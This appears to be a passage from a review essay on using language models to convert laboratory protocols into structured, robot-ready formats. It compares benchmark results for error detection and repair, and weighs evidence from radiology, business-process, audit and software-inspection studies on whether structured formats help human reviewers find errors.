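BioPlanner defined new functions for every protocol, so one protocol might use `Mix` and another `MixSubstance` for the same action, and a model could lose marks for choosing the wrong name. *ProtoMed-LLM* (Yi, Lim and Yoon, 2024), also known as ProtocoLLM, replaced these functions with a fixed list of 17 actions, such as `Transfer`, `Centrifuge` and `Wait`.

Three of the 17 actions are for text that does not fit the others: `InvalidAction` for errors and ambiguities, `OtherLanguage` for text that needs translating, and `NoAction` for text that matches nothing on the list. This helps reviewers because a model can mark a sentence as unclear instead of forcing it into the nearest action. However, the models sometimes labeled basic actions as `NoAction` even though they were on the list.

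A fixed list of actions can also hide differences between similar steps. The dye protocol includes a step to shake the plate, but the list has no action for shaking. The closest is `Vortex`, which suggests much more vigorous mixing than a full, open plate should get.

Yi and colleagues had several models convert protocols and used GPT-4's conversions as the reference. Another model, Llama-3, rated the results from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including precision and coverage. GPT-4o came closest to the reference, with an average of 4.06, followed by Cohere+ with 3.94. These scores measure resemblance to GPT-4's conversions, so if GPT-4 left out a washing step, a model that kept it could score lower.

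When Yi and colleagues used the original prose as the reference instead, the best models scored almost the same, with Cohere+ averaging 4.50, GPT-4 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.46. GPT-4 scored 4.67 for coverage but only 3.99 for precision. It may have kept most steps but been less exact about their details, though this depends on how well Llama-3 could judge. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect Llama-3's biases and that GPT-4's conversions may contain errors. All these models are now old, so the ranking doesn't show which one to use today.

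ProtoCode, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, has a narrower scope and uses language models to turn published PCR methods into machine-readable protocols. A PCR program is mostly a short list of temperatures, times and cycle counts, so the values to extract are known in advance and a person can check them quickly. There is no such standard list for the handling instructions that were lost in BioPlanner's pseudocode.

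### Following materials from step to step

Relations between steps need a different kind of check. *Hierarchically Encapsulated Representation for Protocol Design in Self-Driving Labs* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a format that describes a protocol at several levels. At the lowest level, it records each action with its details. Above that, it groups actions with the same purpose. For example, breaking up liver tissue in a bead mill and breaking up bacteria with ultrasound are both homogenisation. The format also records what each material is, how much there is, which step produced it and which step will use it.

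Software can then compare the output of each step with the input of the next. This should catch `pellet_a`, which no step produces, and probably the forgotten onions, which no later step uses. It would not catch an invented shaking speed. Shi and colleagues also use language models for parts of the check, so it lacks the guarantees of a type system.

The format was tested on designing new protocols, with 140 published protocols (1,757 steps) as the correct answers. The test compared seven combinations of formats and ways of using a language model, on measures such as the choice of operations, the order of steps and the parameters. Versions that tracked materials did significantly better than otherwise similar versions that did not, and both kinds beat a version modelled on BioPlanner.

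This is good evidence that richer structure helps a model write a protocol. It is weaker evidence about conversion, where the task is to keep what the author wrote, even if it is unusual. A format that steers a model towards typical protocols could make it "correct" an intentional departure from the usual method.

### Newer systems that limit guessing

Some 2026 systems try to stop the converter from adding information to the protocol. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, the model that reads the prose is instructed to extract only what is in the source document. It also separates the steps a person must do from those the instrument must do. Fixed rules then produce the robot's commands.

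The rules expand a step with four washes into 34 commands and an absorbance reading into 12. Because the rules are the same for every protocol, a laboratory could examine them carefully once, and reviewers could concentrate on the shorter structured version. The developers used the system to run a Bradford assay on their robot. Before the conversion, the user supplies a plate layout that marks which wells hold blanks, standards and samples. Someone filling in that layout for the dye protocol might well notice that the protocol has no blank.

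LabCompiler repairs defects in protocols as it converts them, which makes it harder to tell a correction from a conversion error. To address this, Li and colleagues record the problem, the evidence and the change for every repair. If the evidence does not resolve an ambiguity, the system leaves it for a person to resolve.

### Linking each field to the original words

A reviewer can check a conversion much faster if every field shows the words it came from. Here is how the incubation step of the dye protocol might look:

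| Field | Value | Words in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Assay plate (inferred) | None |
| Duration | 10, unit not stated | "Incubate for 10" |
| Temperature | Room temperature | "at room temperature" |
| Shaking | Not stated | None |

The reviewer can pass quickly over the temperature and spend time on the other three rows. Software can also check that the quoted words appear in the original and contain the number in the field. This would expose the invented 600 revolutions per minute. It would expose "10 minutes" only if the software also compared the units, because the number 10 is in the original.

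To reveal details lost in conversion, the software has to highlight any words in the original that no field uses. Links from fields to words cannot reveal these details, because a lost detail has no field. In the ethanol example, the software would highlight the ammonium acetate and the instruction to vortex and spin down. It would also highlight plenty of harmless text, such as background and friendly advice, and somebody would have to read through it.

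An explicit "not stated" value shows that the protocol left out a detail. Two similar cases need their own labels. The ethanol protocol deliberately lets the reader choose the quantity of water, so "reader's choice" would be more accurate there. Other fields don't apply, such as shaking speed for a plate that stays still. A robot cannot run a step with a missing value, so someone has to choose one first. This takes time, but it gives the decision to a person who knows the experiment.

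Reading the original and the conversion side by side is the most thorough option and takes the longest. The 300 protocols in Yi and colleagues' dataset, BioProt 2.0, average 812 tokens (words or pieces of words) in prose and 624 in pseudocode. Reading both therefore means reading about 77% more text than the prose alone, and the reviewer also has to match each line with its source.

For a routine assay, a laboratory could reasonably have the reviewer read the prose along with a short list of inferred values, missing values and unused words. The list would omit any value that the converter invented but marked as stated and linked to a plausible sentence, so the reviewer should also check a few of the values marked as stated against the original text.

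## Which protocol errors automated checks find and miss

A perfect conversion also preserves every mistake in the original. Li and colleagues, who built LabCompiler, argue that compiling a flawed protocol directly can produce valid code that carries out a scientifically invalid experiment. Code that reads the dye plate at 450 nm is an example.

How much this matters depends on which errors the checks can find. The best recent evidence comes from tests in which researchers planted known kinds of errors or collected real ones, then counted how many a system caught.

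### How LabCompiler repairs a protocol

LabCompiler tries to fix the protocol before compiling it. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searches the prose for suspicious passages and proposes the smallest change that would correct them. A checking step then compares the new text with the original to see whether the change solves the problem and leaves everything else alone. If it doesn't, the model receives the feedback and tries again, up to 12 times.

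One version of the system also has a memory, a set of general notes on what protocol errors look like and how to fix them. It wrote the notes before the test by working through 400 faulty protocols with known corrections, and they did not change during the test.

LabCompiler turns the protocol into a graph only after the repair, and does so in two stages. The first stage records the operations, the materials and the dependencies between steps. The second rewrites the operations using 26 standard actions. For example, adding dye to every occupied well is a single operation in the first stage, but becomes 17 transfers in the second if 17 wells are occupied. Software then assigns groups of actions to suitable devices and leaves the rest to people.

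To test the repairs, Li and colleagues planted one error in each of 2,000 protocols, with 500 protocols for each of four classes:

- a wrong value or reagent, such as incubating at 4 °C instead of 37 °C
- a deleted step that a later step depends on
- a conflict between steps, such as preparing one number of samples and using reagents for another
- an ambiguity, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer" in place of 500 µL of a particular one

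Another 259 protocols contained errors that iGEM student teams had made themselves. Experts found and corrected these errors, and kept only protocols with one clear defect and a defensible correction.

Each system had to name the class of the error and repair the protocol. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each repair 0, 1 or 2, and the averages were converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Biologists also scored 30% of the responses, without knowing which system had written them or how the AI judges had scored them. The biologists' averages were within two points of the AI judges' averages. This supports the averages, although scores for individual repairs could have differed more.

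### Results by class of error

The table compares LabCompiler with Claude Opus 5, which had the best average scores of the seven models that received the protocols directly. Each cell gives the percentage of errors the system classified correctly, followed by the repair score.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler without memory | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | 78.4% / 38.9 | 80.0% / 39.1 | 93.8% / 44.4 |
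| Ambiguity | 47.4% / 25.3 | 49.6% / 30.6 | 64.2% / 35.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 79.4% / 61.2 | 78.8% / 54.0 | 85.6% / 63.9 |
| Conflict between steps | 54.4% / 56.2 | 59.2% / 64.0 | 66.8% / 72.4 |
| Average | 64.9% / 45.4 | 66.9% / 46.9 | 77.6% / 54.0 |

With its memory, LabCompiler recognised 93.8% of the deleted steps as deletions, but its repairs scored only 44.4 on average. Repair is harder because it requires supplying the right step with the right details, not just noticing that something is missing. The average could mean that a little under half the repairs were perfect and the rest useless, or that most were half right. In either case, a reviewer should treat such a repair as a sign of a gap, not as a finished correction.

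The 93.8% may slightly overstate performance. All the systems named deletions far more reliably than ambiguities. MiniMax-M3, the weakest on average, named 68.0% of deletions and 26.6% of ambiguities. An ambiguity caused by a missing number can look like a deletion, so a model that tends to answer "something has been left out" would do well on deletions and badly on ambiguities.

Conflicts between steps show the opposite pattern, with higher scores for repairing the error than for naming its class. This is probably because both conflicting statements are on the page and the rest of the protocol often shows which one is right. In a separate test on 400 protocols, repeated checking raised the repair score by 10.4 points for conflicts and 9.1 for wrong values. It added only 3.3 points for ambiguities and 1.7 for deleted steps, since rereading a protocol cannot recover information that is no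 longer in it.

Ambiguity was the hardest class of error to name and to repair. Nobody could work out that "an appropriate amount" meant 500 µL without knowing the method. LabCompiler is supposed to leave an ambiguity for a person if the evidence does not settle it, but the scoring gives no points for an unresolved defect. A system that asked for the volume would presumably score lower than one that guessed it correctly, even though the question would be more useful to a reviewer.

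The memory came entirely from planted errors, so some of its benefit in the main test could have come from learning how Li and colleagues tend to plant them. That would not help much with mistakes students had made on their own, so those mistakes are a good test of the memory. On them, the memory raised correct classification from 54.4% to 76.8% and the repair score from 45.8 to 55.5. The improvement therefore seems real, though it is much larger for classifying errors than for fixing them.

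### What the graph contributes

LabCompiler finishes correcting errors in the prose before it builds its graph, so the graph doesn't explain these results. Without its memory, LabCompiler beat Claude Opus 5 by only 2.0 percentage points in naming errors and 1.5 points in repairing them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average repair score of 46.75, practically the same as LabCompiler's 46.9.

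LabCompiler improved considerably on its underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which alone named 50.8% of the errors and scored 35.9 for repairs. But the improvement came from checking instructions and repeated attempts, and anyone could use both with ordinary text. The results are therefore weak evidence that structure itself helps to find errors. A better test would give one checker the same faulty protocols as prose and as graphs.

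The graph preserves protocols well. In a test on 50 protocols, the AI judges gave it 96.4 out of 100 for keeping the operations, 96.2 for details and 94.6 for the relations between steps. When Li and colleagues skipped the first stage and went straight to the 26 standard actions, the scores fell to between 85 and 89. A checker that used the graph would therefore have a fairly faithful version of the protocol, but it would be least reliable on the links between steps, which a search for cross-step conflicts depends on.

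More of the protocol is lost when the graph is converted into code for the robot. In a test on 100 protocols, an average of 63.3% of the work meant for machines became code that passed the device checks. The average score for carrying out the intended experiment was 53.8 out of 100, counting any part without working code as zero. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that code that passed scored roughly 85 out of 100, so code can pass every device check and still depart from what the protocol intended.

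### False alarms on sound protocols

Every protocol in LabCompiler's error tests contained an error, so the tests could not measure how often a system would find fault with a sound protocol. Real reviewers also see sound protocols, and language models are prone to suggesting changes. *LABBench2* prompts models for a single important error because they otherwise tend to propose several.

*BioPRM* reports a test on 2,649 protocols of no more than seven steps, including 1,345 labelled as correct. The BioPRM checker is a fairly small language model trained on more than 22,000 labelled protocols. The table compares it with three general models.

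| Checker | Flawed protocols flagged | Sound protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 9.5% |
| BioPRM | 79.6% | 9.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged half the sound protocols. Qwen3.8-flash-next wrongly flagged far fewer, but it missed about half the flawed ones. Only BioPRM had both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, helped by training on errors made in the same way as those in the test.

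The comparison is a little unfair to the general models, because they had to answer with a single digit and no written reasoning, and because stronger models from the same companies exist. Some of the "sound" protocols may also contain real defects, since nobody manually reviewed those taken from an existing dataset. Setty and colleagues had the same problem with the supposedly correct robot scripts.

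About half the protocols in the test were flawed. Where errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings. If a laboratory checked 100 protocols and 20 were flawed, then at the rates in the table BioPRM would flag about 16 of the flawed protocols and 7 or 8 of the sound ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be right. GPT-6 Luna would flag 15 flawed protocols and 34 sound ones, so less than a third of its warnings would be right.

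BioPRM also had to locate and classify each error. It did best on unsuitable actions and worst on unmet prerequisites, such as using a material that no earlier step has prepared, where it correctly identified only 49.0% of the affected steps. LabCompiler correctly classified 93.8% of deleted steps, which are similar errors, but its task was quite different. Every protocol it had to classify was certain to contain an error, while BioPRM had to determine whether each step contained one.

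### Checklists and open-ended review in AutoLabs

How a model is told to check its work can also affect which errors it finds. *AutoLabs* (2025) compares 20 versions of its system for automated chemistry. Each version planned each of five experiments ten times. In some versions, the model went through a list of common errors, with a separate question for each. In others, it reread the whole procedure up to five times, looking for any mistake.

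The checklist made the sequence of steps more accurate. Open-ended rereading worked better for the amounts of chemicals, reducing the error in them by 37% in the most basic version and by more than half in the others. It is hard to tell whether the open-ended question was responsible, because the rereading always used a reasoning model, o3-mini, whereas some of the plans came from GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers. The stronger reviewer may explain much of the difference. Both models are now old, and current ones would make fewer of these mistakes.

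One experiment called for ethylene carbonate supplied as a 1% solution, which models without reasoning treated as pure. A 500 µL sample that should contain 0.2% ethylene carbonate needs 100 µL of the solution, but someone who assumed it was pure would add only 1 µL. Both are valid volumes with valid units, so checking those alone would miss the mistake. Software could catch it by tracking concentrations, but only if the protocol recorded the solution's strength correctly.

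The developers also gave the models calculation tools, which had a similar weakness. One tool worked out a solution's concentration from its name, but the model entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the tool returned the wrong concentration. A fixed program can calculate correctly and still return a wrong answer if a language model supplies the inputs.

People missed errors too. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an expert systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved its results significantly but overlooked missing stirring speeds, cap settings on the wrong plate and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. Finding these errors requires no knowledge of chemistry. A required field would expose the missing speeds, and a rule that tracked each plate could catch the misplaced cap settings. For these errors, fixed rules would probably have been a better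 safeguard than a second expert.

Asking people to settle ambiguities also has limits, since it helps only if they know the answers. When non-experts answered AutoLabs' questions, the results were less accurate than when the system settled the ambiguities itself.

### ProtoPilot's device gates

ProtoPilot, the system introduced in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, runs three fixed checks on its robot code. The code must be valid Python, its parameters must match the detailed instructions for the device, and the manufacturer's software must be able to export it. The export fails if two items need the same place on the deck, a volume is outside the pipette's range, or the labware is incompatible.

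The developers tested 13 systems on 294 tasks and also scored how faithfully the code followed the protocol. Results from four of the systems show that the two measures have little relation to each other. Two of these four are specialised systems, including LabScript-AI, and the other two are general language models.

| System | Passed all three gates | Fidelity to the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 96.6% | 94.1% |
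| LabScript-AI | 64.6% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.5 followed the protocols most closely of the 13 systems, but its code failed more than 80% of the time. Many of these failures probably had more to do with the manufacturer's software requirements than with the experiment, but they were still obstacles to running the code.

The parameter gate misses errors that ProtoPilot makes when it turns vague instructions into definite values. ProtoPilot does this before it writes the code, and the gate compares the code with instructions that already contain those values. If the system had turned "Incubate for 10" into ten hours, the instructions and the code would agree, and the code would pass the gate.

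Scientific quality needs a different kind of check. ProtoPilot's developers used a rubric with seven criteria, including whether the parameters are sound and the method is consistent. They also had three laboratory scientists rank the output of seven systems for 34 requests, without knowing which system produced which output. The three scientists ranked ProtoPilot first for 82%, 38% and 91% of the requests, an average of 70.6%. Their agreement on the full rankings was moderate, at 0.495 on a scale from 0 to 1.

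Averaged over all the requests, the experts' ranking of the seven systems was very close to the rubric's (correlation 0.929). This is a good reason to use the rubric to compare systems, but it does not show that the rubric would find a particular error in a particular protocol. The scientists' disagreements also suggest that even experts may judge the same protocol quite differently.

Some problems appeared only in the laboratory. In one DNA assembly experiment, bacteria grew on a control plate that should have stayed empty, and they covered the sample plates so thickly that nobody could pick out single colonies. ProtoPilot attributed this to antibiotic in the plates that had lost its activity and to too much liquid spread on them. The experiment worked with fresh plates and less liquid. A check of the protocol's text might have flagged the volume, but it could not have detected the spoiled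 antibiotic. Growth on the control plate showed that something was wrong, so a protocol without that control could let such a fault go unnoticed.

### Errors that nobody planted

Larger benchmarks show how models have progressed but give less detail on each class of error. *BioProBench* (2025) has five kinds of task, including error correction, all based on about 27,000 protocols. Its developers' website, *BioPro Project*, lists scores of 56% to 63% on error correction for several older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The 2026 version of *BioProBench* covers ten models and still reports that performance drops markedly on tasks that need deep reasoning, exact quantities or awareness of safety.

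Current models do much better than GPT-4o at troubleshooting when they can choose from a list of answers. On 108 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and people 79%. Li and colleagues report 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86% for LabCompiler. LabCompiler's own benchmark gives no answers to choose from, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average repair score there was only 43.4. The scales are different, but the results indicate that models find it easier to recognise a good correction than to produce one.

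Some tasks in BenchBench-Protocol are closer to a reviewer's work. In 38 of the 149 tasks, the model must audit a plan and identify what is missing, in the wrong order or unsupported. The tasks come from real changes to protocols, so they are not limited to errors that somebody thought to plant. The models' overall scores cover all the tasks, so they don't measure auditing alone.

Sivakumar and colleagues also had each model try every task ten times. Counting only the best attempt at each task raises Claude Opus 5's score from 59.2% to 75.3%, so the model can often find points that it misses on a single attempt. A laboratory could run a checker several times and combine the warnings, but the false alarms would also add up, and somebody would have to sort them from the correct warnings.

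The scores depend somewhat on the grader. GPT-5.6 Terra marked all the answers. When Claude Opus 5 marked a sample of 20 tasks, its scores averaged 5.7 points higher overall and 10.6 points higher for its own answers. Both graders ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal reports that the models tended to assume a measurement translates directly into a result without considering calibration, treat a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and overlook small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. The first error matters for the dye assay, which needs both standards and a blank. Catching the other two depends partly on details that a protocol rarely records.

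### Fixed rules and AI checkers compared

The table collects these results for the four classes of defect in the dye protocol. Each percentage is the share of planted errors that Claude Opus 5 or LabCompiler with its memory named correctly.

| Class of error | Fixed rules | AI checkers | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or incomplete parameter | Catch an empty field or missing unit if the format requires one | 47% and 64% | Choosing the value |
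| Cross-step inconsistency | Catch conflicts in any quantity or container they track | 54% and 67% | Deciding which number is wrong, if the text doesn't show it |
| Scientific error | Miss it unless somebody has written a rule for that assay | 79% and 86% | Telling a mistake from a deliberate choice |
| Omission | Catch it if it makes a later step impossible or a template requires the item | 78% and 94%, but with poor repairs | Supplying the missing step and noticing missing controls |

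AI checkers and fixed rules have almost opposite strengths. AI checkers had the most trouble naming ambiguities, but a simple units check finds a missing unit every time if it covers the field and works reliably, which BioPlanner's does not. AI checkers were much better with wrong values and reagents, which fixed rules mostly miss. A laboratory that can use both therefore has good reason to do so.

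Structured formats make the clearest difference for checks based on fixed rules, because these need numbers in defined fields. An AI checker can read numbers in a sentence, though it may overlook a conflict. Even in a structured format, only a person or a language model would detect that a vague phrase in a free-text field, such as "heat gently", gives no temperature.

An AI checker's warning about a scientific error should be treated as a possible error for a person to check. A checker that rightly flags 450 nm in the dye protocol might also flag the variant of the assay that uses this wavelength on purpose. Someone who knows why the author chose the wavelength can quickly tell whether it is a mistake. The high rate of false alarms among general models suggests that such checks will often be needed.

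Missing controls are the least tested kind of omission. LabCompiler would not delete the blank in its tests, because no later step depends on it, and *BioPRM* excludes optional details. Neither test measures how often an AI checker would notice a missing blank.

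## Whether people find errors faster in structured formats

Researchers have tested software checkers on thousands of faulty protocols but have done little testing of human reviewers. There appears to be no published experiment in which reviewers looked for errors in the same laboratory protocols presented in two or more formats. The belief that explicit steps help reviewers and the belief that ordinary sentences suit them better both rest on examples and on experiments from other fields.

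Two laboratory studies came fairly close to testing whether people find errors faster in structured formats. In the study by O'Donoghue and colleagues, the scientist who corrected the pseudocode always had the original prose alongside. Li and colleagues had five reviewers, all with doctorates and about three to five years of laboratory experience, go through 400 protocols with planted errors. The reviewers could see each error's labeled location and class and judged whether the labels were right, so they did not have to find the errors themselves.

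The nearest real comparisons come from radiology, accounting and software engineering, where people also read documents closely and can do harm by missing something.

### Radiology reports as prose and as items

A radiology report tells the doctor who requested a scan what a specialist saw in it. In *Free Text Versus Structured Format*, Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck (2005) took 12 real prose reports and made a structured version of each with the same content. Sixteen senior medical students each read six reports in prose and six in structured form. They answered ten multiple-choice questions about each report and could look back at it as often as they liked.

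Format made no significant difference to the number of correct answers, the time taken or the correct answers per minute. The students averaged 8.35 correct answers out of ten and 351 seconds per report, according to AuntMinnie's *Format no factor in report efficiency*. Given the spread of the results, 192 readings would probably have been enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 correct answers or 45 seconds per report. The experiment could have missed a saving of 20 seconds, but it is unlikely to have missed a large advantage for either format.

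Even so, 73% of the students said afterwards that they preferred a structured report, and 20% preferred a narrative one. Practising doctors seem to feel the same way. In *Radiology report*, a survey of physicians who order scans, 67.1% preferred structured reports and 17.1% preferred free text. A laboratory that asked its reviewers which format they preferred could easily get a clear answer unrelated to how many errors they found.

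About half the students wanted the radiologist to express uncertainty in words, and far fewer wanted a scale. Words may also be better for explaining a protocol's reasons and doubts, which would favour leaving a free-text field beside the coded ones.

This null result applies only partly to protocols. Each question told the students what to look for, and the answer was somewhere in the report. A reviewer of the dye protocol has to notice, without being asked, that it doesn't say which well is the blank. Headings might still help reviewers notice that kind of gap, but the experiment could not have shown this. The result does count against the simpler idea that dividing any document into fields helps people extract facts faster.

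Structured formats may still help readers remember what they read. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports* describes work that Bryan Buckley, of a Dublin hospital, presented in 2017. Clinicians remembered the findings and the diagnosis significantly better after reading structured reports than after unstructured ones. Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck's students didn't need to remember anything because they could look again. A protocol reviewer can also look again, but has to remember the 20 mL to notice that it conflicts with a later line.

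Structured formats also affect the people who write in them, with mixed results. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009) describes an experiment in which reports became less complete and less accurate when writers had to pick standard phrases from menus. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a more recent experiment in which eight readers interpreted chest X-rays and wrote reports. It found no evidence that accuracy differed between free text and a structured form, though readers did better when AI had filled in the form first. In chemistry, Willoughby and Frey (2016) found that templates could make records of experiments more complete but could also lose personal elements of the researcher's account. A format that suits the reviewer could therefore worsen the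 document under review. None of these experiments covers protocols written by an AI model.

### Diagrams, numbered steps and training

Researchers have compared diagrams and text as ways of describing business procedures for decades. In *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012) tested 196 university students on the procedures of an imaginary financial company's project office. The diagrams used BPMN, a standard kind of flowchart with boxes for activities and diamonds for decisions. The text was laid out rather like a well-organised laboratory protocol, with numbered steps that each had a person, an action and an object, followed by a list of exceptions.

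To measure how much they could guess, the students first answered six questions after reading a passage that contained none of the answers. They then answered the same questions after reading the procedures in one form, and again after reading them in the other. The students in Eindhoven and Berlin had training in process diagrams, while those in Sydney came from a range of courses and had none. The table gives the average scores out of six.

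| Group | Read first | Students | Before reading | After the first form | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | Diagrams | 74 | 1.96 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Eindhoven | Text | 55 | 1.78 | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| Berlin | Diagrams | 13 | 1.77 | 2.85 | 2.54 |
| Berlin | Text | 13 | 1.62 | 2.77 | 2.85 |
| Sydney | Diagrams | 19 | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Sydney | Text | 22 | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.55 |

Ottensooser and colleagues found that everyone learned something from the text, but only the trained students learned a significant amount from the diagrams alone. Neither form was significantly better in a direct comparison, although the trained students' advantage with diagrams was close to significant.

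The finding about training is plausible, but it rests on the 19 untrained students who read the diagrams first. They also differed from the others in university, subject and how they joined the study. Students who felt comfortable with flowcharts gained no more from the diagrams than others did. Those who read a lot of fiction seemed to gain more from the text than others did, and less from the diagrams.

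Reading order affected the untrained students' scores, which were 3.55 when the diagrams followed the text and only 2.53 when the text followed the diagrams. A second reading of any kind might help, but the difference between the two orders suggests that people can understand an otherwise puzzling diagram if they have already learned its content from the text. A biologist who has never seen LabOP's graphs or Culsma's arrows would therefore do well to read the sentences before the formal version. That means reading the protocol twice, and the experiment measured understanding, not time.

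Its questions were also factual, such as what happens when somebody changes the scope of a project. People need to understand a procedure's instructions to find mistakes in them, but understanding is not enough. A student could have scored six out of six on the dye protocol by correctly reporting that the reader measures at 450 nm, without checking whether that wavelength was right for the dye.

### Looking up a fact and judging the whole

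Ritchi, Jans and colleagues separated these two kinds of work in *The influence of business process representation on performance of different task types* (2020). Participants studied two business procedures, one for receiving goods and a longer one for buying and paying for them. Each person saw one procedure as a BPMN diagram and the other as continuous text. The researchers derived the text from the diagram by fixed rules, so both versions contained the same information.

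People then did four tasks. They looked up facts and sequences, answered questions that required some inference, listed as many risks in the procedure as they could, and filled in words missing from the text. They could no longer see the description during the last two tasks. The table shows the experts' results on the longer procedure.

| Task | Score with diagram | Score with text | Minutes with diagram | Minutes with text |
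|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts and sequences | 18.30 | 11.79 | 7.78 | 10.71 |
| Drawing inferences | 7.73 | 6.39 | 3.64 | 2.71 |
| Listing risks | No significant difference | | No significant difference | |
| Filling in missing words | 10.32 | 13.76 | No significant difference | |

Diagrams gave a large advantage for looking things up but none for listing risks, which is the task most like reviewing a protocol. Experts and novices did differ significantly in listing risks, on both procedures. The advantage of text for filling in missing words is weaker evidence than it seems, because the words came from the text itself, which half the participants had never read.

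Two things weaken these results. Ritchi and colleagues analysed data from only 167 of the 345 people who finished, excluding the rest for unusual times, signs of interruption or outlying results. People also listed the risks from memory, so they could not benefit from a format that makes a page easier to search.

The pattern makes sense if a format helps when it puts the items a reviewer has to compare close together. Two descriptions with the same facts can require different amounts of searching. For the dye shortage, a structured format that printed the three relevant numbers side by side would remove the need to search, while one that listed 96 transfers between them would make the search longer. Neither format would help a reviewer check the wavelength.

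Making things easier to find helps more in long documents. In Ritchi and colleagues' experiment, diagrams gave experts about twice the advantage in looking up facts when the procedure was longer (255 words rather than 136), though the two procedures also differed in other ways. The dye protocol has fewer than 100 words, so a format that only made things easier to find would help little. Clinical trial protocols are much longer, and Treweek (2019), in *Protocols—more structure, less 'Wuthering Heights'*, argues that they need more structure because people dip into them to find particular things, whereas they read a novel from the beginning. Treweek reports no experiment, but his argument fits the results for looking up facts.

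Ritchi and colleagues also list 18 earlier experiments on text and diagrams. Accuracy was higher with the diagram in eight of them, with text in three, and with both together in two. The other five were inconclusive. In five of the 18, the text was pseudocode. Accuracy was higher with the diagram in two of these and with the pseudocode in two, and one was inconclusive. All five compared pseudocode with some kind of diagram, so they don't show whether people read pseudocode better or worse than prose.

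A document's content can matter more than its form. In *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation*, Shneiderman gave people a 223-line computer program and various aids to understanding it. Some aids described the order of the program's steps, and others described how it stored its data. The information about data helped more, and it made no difference whether it was presented as text or as a picture. In a laboratory protocol, the nearest equivalent to stored data is the contents of each tube and plate, so a plain table of containers and volumes might help a reviewer more than a diagram of the steps. This is a guess based on one program in one old language, but it would be easy to test.

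### Finding safeguards that are missing

Auditors face a problem fairly similar to the missing blank when they examine a company's internal controls, which are safeguards such as requiring a second person to approve each payment. When a safeguard is absent, nothing in the description of the procedure looks wrong.

Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009), in *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, asked 395 experienced auditors to find missing controls. Some received a flowchart of the procedure, and all received a form for listing controls, either blank or already filled in by the client. Auditors with a flowchart and a blank form found significantly more missing controls than any other group. The other three groups did about equally well, so the flowchart helped only auditors who had to fill in the form themselves.

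This is the best evidence that a format can help people notice an omission. But a completed form seems to have cancelled the benefit, perhaps because the auditors checked what the client had listed instead of asking what should be there. An AI-written protocol with a neat "Controls" section is a completed form of this kind. Bierstaker and colleagues recommend evaluating the design before reading the client's documentation. Similarly, a reviewer of the dye protocol could take a minute to write down the controls a protein assay needs before looking at the ones listed.

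Auditors know what a sound purchasing procedure looks like, just as biochemists know what belongs on a Bradford assay plate. The benefit of a structured format might not extend to a new method, because reviewers wouldn't know what the method should include and so couldn't fill in a blank form.

Questions can prompt people to look for weaknesses. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, studied how auditors find weaknesses in the design of controls, and concluded that those who give up standard questionnaires may lose important benefits. Checklists have been less successful in software engineering.

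### Telling each reviewer what to look for

Before a program is built, engineers write down what it must do in a requirements specification, then inspect the specification for faults much as a colleague inspects a protocol. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta tested three inspection methods with 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers, working in teams of three. Some teams received only a list of fault types and searched as they saw fit. Others had a checklist of detailed questions. In the remaining teams, each member followed a written procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

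Every team read two specifications, one for a water-level monitoring system with 42 known faults and one for a car's cruise control with 26. None of the faults had been planted. Each reviewer had up to two hours per document, and then the team met to combine its findings. The table shows the average share of the known faults that teams reported.

| Reading method | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control | Students, water level | Students, cruise control |
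|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | 24% | 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% | 57% | 45% |

Scenarios raised the professionals' average to 38%, from 21% for checklists and free search combined. The students' average rose from 35% to 51%. Checklists were no better than free search in either group. The professionals' figures are uncertain because each is an average of only two teams, but the students' results show the same pattern.

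Most of each specification was written in a formal, table-based notation intended to be precise. Everyone had attended two 75-minute lectures on the notation and inspection methods, yet three professionals searching freely still missed about three-quarters of the known faults. There was no prose version for comparison, so prose might have been worse, but these figures show that errors can still be hard to find in a formal document.

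The students, who were taking a graduate course in formal methods, did better than the professionals throughout. Greater familiarity with this sort of notation may be part of the reason, but the groups differed in too many other ways to be sure. If familiarity does explain it, two and a half hours of teaching is not enough, and a biologist who reviews a formal protocol twice a year would not become fluent.

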